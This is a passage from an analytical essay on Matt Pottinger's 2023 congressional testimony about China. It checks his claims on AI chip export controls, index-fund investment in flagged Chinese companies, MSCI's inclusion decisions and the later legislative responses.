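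Pottinger's two positions mostly fit together. In 2023 he never proposed selling China the best AI chips, and he praised rules that blocked them. He wanted to keep China dependent on foreign chips in general by withholding the means of making them, whereas supporters of H200 sales hoped to keep it dependent by selling it chips. If Beijing is determined to replace foreign chips whatever happens, as Pottinger believes, then sales alone can't keep it dependent, but a shortage of good chipmaking machines might.

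In 2023 Pottinger treated chips mainly as a source of economic leverage and barely mentioned AI. By 2026 he thought AI would decide who leads in virtually every other technology, so he wanted to deny China the computing power itself. This is in tension with his earlier comparison of chips to oil, in which he wrote that the goal shouldn't be to cut off Beijing's supply, since he was now asking Congress to cut off the most valuable chips. He also welcomed the idea of China spending hundreds of billions of dollars on its own chips "only to stay in second place", which assumes that the spending will fail to close the gap.

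The case for dependence also has a weakness. According to Mollman, Huang told senators that Nvidia had defended its licence applications by arguing that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. If that is true, the sales would give Washington little leverage over the military, the part of China it most wants to restrain.

Since then, the US has both loosened and tightened its chip controls. Under the January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department reviews applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include certifying that American customers have enough supply. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.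 On November 16 the department filed a rule to restrict Chinese companies from renting computing power, a practice Pottinger had complained about in January. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H200s. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that issued it. Enforcement remains in dispute. Rhodium Group recounts reports that Commerce had paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the bureau. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23. In Congress, the AI OVERWATCH Act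 would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), but the ban would apparently not cover the H200. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the act and other chip bills to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed them.

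## Limits on investment, and how the committee responded

In his written statement, Pottinger listed capital among the things to restrict but did not argue for restricting it. He made that argument near the end of the hearing, in answers to Republicans Ashley Hinson of Iowa, Andy Barr of Kentucky and Blaine Luetkemeyer of Missouri. He got some details wrong, but the problem he described was real.

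### How savers come to own Chinese military suppliers

Hinson asked how American money reaches the party and its army, and Pottinger's main answer was index funds. An index is a list of securities with a weight for each, usually based on the company's market value. MSCI, a New York company, compiles the leading indexes of foreign shares. Many funds buy the securities in an index in the same proportions, so their managers don't need to assess each company. If MSCI adds a Chinese shipbuilder, these funds buy its shares, and a teacher whose pension is invested in one of them becomes a part-owner without hearing about it.

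The committee opened an inquiry into MSCI and BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, in August 2023 and published the results the following April. According to its report, *How American Financial Institutions Provide Billions of Dollars to PRC Companies*, a $71 billion BlackRock emerging-markets fund had 0.78 percent of its money in Chinese companies that the US government had blacklisted or otherwise flagged, or $78 of every $10,000 invested. In BlackRock's main China fund, the figure was about $300 of every $10,000.

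The committee found $6.5 billion invested in 63 flagged companies across 526 funds. Pottinger had told Barr that "hundreds of billions of dollars" had gone to opaque Chinese firms, many of them involved in human-rights abuses, and cited Roger Robinson, a former Reagan administration official who was trying to calculate the total. Pottinger's figure is plausible for all American holdings of Chinese securities, most of which were in companies on no blacklist. The committee counted only flagged companies and left out private equity and venture capital. Still, the $6.5 billion it found was at most a few percent of Pottinger's figure.

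Even the smaller figure is easy to misread. The largest holding, at $1.1 billion, was in China Overseas Land & Investment, a property developer. The committee counted it because of its ties to a large state construction company that also builds military bases. Companies linked to AVIC, which makes China's J-20 stealth fighter, accounted for $178 million. When a fund buys shares on a stock exchange, it pays the previous owner of the shares, not the company. Companies do benefit indirectly, because higher share prices make it cheaper for them to raise money later, but that benefit is worth much less than $6.5 billion in cash.

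### Did Beijing pressure MSCI?

Pottinger told Hinson that MSCI had resisted adding more Chinese companies until Beijing threatened to withhold data and licences. He said the number of Chinese companies on the indexes then "tripled, quadrupled, quintupled".

Pottinger was drawing on press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2019 that Chinese asset managers had broken off talks with MSCI in 2015 and 2016, on official instructions, after the company declined to add shares listed in mainland China. China's stock exchanges had also threatened to cut off the price data MSCI supplied to its customers.

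MSCI resisted the pressure at first. In June 2016 it again refused to add mainland Chinese shares to its global benchmark, saying that big investors wanted better access to the mainland market, according to BusinessLive's *MSCI declines to add domestic Chinese shares to global benchmark* (2016). A year later it agreed to add 222 large mainland companies. He and Ye reported in *MSCI's A-share nod brings Chinese stocks into the global mainstream* that MSCI credited Stock Connect, a trading link with Hong Kong that lets foreigners buy mainland shares. In February 2019 MSCI announced that it would count 20 percent of the eligible value of mainland shares when setting their weights, up from 5 percent, and said the proposal had "overwhelming support from investors" (MSCI, 2019).

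Henry Fernandez, MSCI's chief executive, insisted that there had been "zero politics" in the decision, though finews.asia noted that critics found his explanation vague. Support was also less uniform than the announcement suggested, since BlackRock had told MSCI that it preferred 10 percent. But MSCI set conditions for the Chinese authorities to meet before it would even consult investors about a further increase, and the figure was still 20 percent when the committee reported five years later. There is good reporting that Beijing applied pressure, but no public proof that the pressure changed the outcome, and any influence it had ended fairly soon.

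Pottinger's multiples roughly fit the weight of mainland shares in MSCI's emerging-markets index, which rose from 0.7 to 3.3 percent when the company made the 2019 change. But the new shares mostly displaced Chinese shares listed elsewhere, chiefly in Hong Kong, so China's total weight rose only from 30.9 to 31.9 percent. With about $1.9 trillion following the index, that rise is large in dollars, at about $19 billion, but far less than fivefold. The shift towards the mainland still matters for Pottinger's argument, because about two-thirds of the flagged securities the committee found trade in Shanghai or Shenzhen.

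### A thousand companies and 68

Barr asked Pottinger whether the government should coordinate its blacklists. Pottinger replied that the Commerce Department had 1,000 Chinese companies on its export control list, while the Treasury Department barred Americans from investing in only 68. He thought the right number was probably "several tens of thousands".

The figure of 68 is correct. President Biden's June 2021 order named 59 companies, and Treasury added nine more that December. The figure of 1,000 looks high. Commerce officials counted somewhat more than 600 Chinese parties on the Entity List around the time of the hearing, and some of those were universities, research institutes and individuals. Pottinger may have been including Commerce's other lists, but the gap he was pointing to was large either way.

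"Several tens of thousands" is much harder to defend. The Treasury list restricts only publicly traded securities, and China's mainland exchanges had only about 5,000 listed companies, so a list that long would consist mostly of companies with no traded shares to ban. Pottinger may have been including subsidiaries and private firms, but restricting investment in those would require changing the law, since adding their names to the existing list would do little.

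He also told Hinson that there was already a legal basis for stopping investment in military companies, but that Treasury wasn't enforcing it. The committee's figures for 2023 suggest a different problem.

| List | What it restricts | US fund money in listed companies | US fund money in their subsidiaries and affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury investment list | Trading in the companies' securities | None found | $2.86 billion |
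| Commerce's Entity List | Exports to them without a licence | $359 million | $934 million |
| Defense Department list of Chinese military companies | Not investment; it identifies military companies operating in the United States | $671 million | $4.66 billion |

(Many companies are on more than one list, so the rows overlap.)

The funds were obeying the ban, which did not cover subsidiaries, and the other lists did not ban investment. The committee stated that none of the investment it had found was illegal. Pottinger had grounds to criticise Treasury for timidity because it could have named more companies, but more enforcement of the existing ban would have changed very little.

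The lists differ because officials wrote them for different purposes. To put an organisation on the Entity List, Commerce has to be concerned about what it might do with American goods, so the list can include a university laboratory even though nobody can buy its shares. To ban investment in a company, Treasury has to decide that it works in China's defence or surveillance industries, or is owned or controlled by a company that does, and it may have to defend that decision in court. In March 2021 a federal judge blocked the government from applying an earlier version of the investment ban to Xiaomi, a phone maker, because there was so little evidence that it was a military company.

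There is still a good case for aligning the lists, since it makes little sense for American savers to support the share price of a company that Washington is trying to hold back. A single list would also be easier for fund managers to follow. The main drawback is that Commerce would have to consider financial markets whenever it wanted to stop a shipment, and might list fewer companies as a result. Another, which Barr raised, is that other investors can buy what Americans sell. Pottinger answered that allies tend to follow the American lead sooner or later, and that no other market could replace the "massive liquidity" of America's.

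Barr wanted much narrower measures than Pottinger did. He asked for "surgical" sanctions confined to national security and warned his colleagues not to counter China "by becoming more like China", meaning through industrial policy and broad controls that would cast doubt on America's commitment to markets. Pottinger agreed with him about coordination but then proposed a list several hundred times longer than the existing one. Barr's time ran out before anyone could ask how such a long list fit with his call for surgical sanctions.

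Luetkemeyer asked how to deter fund managers such as BlackRock from promoting China. Pottinger answered that companies obey limits if the government sets them clearly, and MSCI's conduct supports this. In 2019 Fernandez defended MSCI's indexes to Senator Marco Rubio by writing that no US law prohibited them, according to Bloomberg's *Rubio Duels With MSCI Over Investors' Money in Chinese Stocks*. After President Trump banned investment in certain military companies in November 2020, MSCI removed seven of them. When officials later took some companies off the list, MSCI put them back in its indexes within one to three months after they became eligible. This is also evidence against relying on companies to follow McMaster's "do no harm" rule voluntarily.

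In the same exchange, Luetkemeyer observed that America's trade deficit with China, about $383 billion, was larger than the roughly $300 billion a year he had read China spends on policing and surveilling its people. He asked whether Americans were therefore paying for the surveillance, and Pottinger said he thought that was fair. That conclusion doesn't really follow, because the deficit is the difference between what the two countries' buyers spend on each other's goods, and most of it goes to companies and their suppliers. Beijing taxes some of that income, but this supports a much weaker claim than the one Pottinger accepted.

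### Agreement and dissent

Most members of both parties accepted Pottinger's account of the Chinese Communist Party and asked him to apply it to their own areas of interest. Foran called the evening a "rare demonstration of unity" in *Bipartisan lawmakers warn of China threat at select committee's first hearing*.

Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, came closest to challenging Pottinger. Kim began with Pottinger's earlier testimony that the January 6 attack had emboldened America's enemies, and Pottinger agreed with him that showing democracy works is a critical part of the competition. Kim asked whether a default on the national debt would also help Beijing's story. Pottinger said that people understand democracies are messy, and that a messy process is fine if it follows the rules. Kim then said that many of the six principles in the written statement felt "very reactionary", apparently meaning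 reactive. He found no discussion of investing in the American economy, healing American democracy or building a coalition.

According to the House Select Committee on the CCP transcript, Pottinger replied that these were "certainly" as central as his six points, and that he had spent a massive amount of his time in office on alliances. But he said the party was the "protagonist" for now, and the United States had to react to the damage already done before it could take the initiative. This reasonably explains his order of priorities, but not why three subjects he considered central were missing from his principles. Kim was a little unfair about coalitions, since Pottinger had written of coordinated deterrence and of technology controlled by the United States "and its allies". Kim had a stronger point on the economy, because the only domestic investment Pottinger had asked for was in the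 defence industry.

Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, applied Pottinger's word "constrainment" to regional trade. He wanted Congress to help revive the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the regional trade agreement that Trump had abandoned in 2017, and said that this would send a strong signal about constraining Chinese aggression. Giving China's neighbours an alternative to China fit well with Pottinger's written proposal to tilt America's own economic ties with the country. McMaster doubted that there was much appetite for a multilateral deal and suggested bilateral ones.

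Raja Krishnamoorthi opened by rejecting any war with China, including a cold one. Pottinger had written that it does little good to keep repeating this when the party "has been stealthily waging one against us for years". He told Kim much the same, adding that he did not relish a cold war. The disagreement went almost unnoticed, and nobody asked either man what would follow if Pottinger was right. The difference matters because a government that believes it is already in a cold war will accept greater sacrifices to win it, including economic ones.

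The two protesters accused the committee of "saber-rattling" and of amplifying "Asian hate", according to the Washington Examiner's *Six takeaways from House China committee's first prime-time hearing* (2023). McMaster told the members that such outbursts reflected the influence of the United Front Work Department, the party's arm for winning over outsiders, but he offered no evidence about these two people. Scott Paul pointed out that they would have had no right to protest in China. Ro Khanna said he disagreed with them but respected them, and hoped the police would not arrest them just for speaking.

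That week, the columnist Fareed Zakaria wrote in The Washington Post that Washington had fallen into groupthink on China. The one-sided witness list supports his claim. A policy that both parties support is not necessarily wrong, but people test it less. The day after the hearing, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told reporters that Americans should drop their ideological bias and "zero-sum Cold War mentality" and stop portraying the party as a threat.

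### What Congress and the White House did next

The committee returned to most of these subjects, but it had already planned to study them, and there is no sign that Pottinger's testimony was the reason. In December 2023 it published *Reset, Prevent, Build*, which made nearly 150 economic recommendations. The report proposed higher tariffs on China and measures to keep American capital and technology from helping the Chinese military. It also called for investment in American research and closer economic ties with allies, much of what Kim and Auchincloss had found missing.

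BlackRock denied wrongdoing when the committee began its inquiry into BlackRock and MSCI, according to the South China Morning Post's *BlackRock, MSCI draw scrutiny from US congressional committee over capital flow*. Both companies cooperated, and each told the committee that it had little discretion to exclude particular companies. MSCI and its rivals said that fund managers could always license a custom index without the flagged companies, while the managers said that their funds merely reflected the indexes. But one of BlackRock's actively managed China funds had 6.66 percent of its money in flagged companies, compared with 4.20 percent for its benchmark index. This fund supports Pottinger's charge of poor stewardship better than the index funds do, because its managers chose the shares.

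The committee asked Congress to ban active and passive investment in companies on any of nine government lists, and in their parents, subsidiaries and affiliates. This goes further than coordinating the lists, and much further than Barr's surgical sanctions. The ban would cover property developers and makers of railway carriages as well as fighter jets.

The government has instead focused on private deals. In August 2023 President Biden ordered Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI. The rules took effect on January 2, 2025. They ban some deals, such as a venture capitalist buying a stake in a company developing AI for military use, and require investors to notify Treasury of others. In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law through the annual defence act. The act added hypersonic systems and high-performance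 computing to the technologies covered, and gave Treasury until about March 2027 to write new rules.

Both the 2025 rules and the new law generally exempt publicly traded securities. The committee objected to this exemption when Treasury first proposed it, because it leaves index funds unrestricted. Washington now restricts the venture capital that McMaster complained about, but most of the investment Pottinger described to Hinson remains legal. The exemption is defensible, because a fund that buys a small stake on an exchange doesn't give the company the expertise or contacts that a venture capitalist might. But the exemption does little for savers who don't know what their fund owns.

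Gallagher's first question was about TikTok, and Pottinger answered that no safeguards could credibly deal with the risk while a Chinese company controlled the app. Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi later introduced the bill that became the April 2024 law requiring ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app or face a ban. After repeated delays, a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American business in January 2026. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the venture, so the deal does not fully remove Pottinger's larger worry that the party could influence what Americans see.
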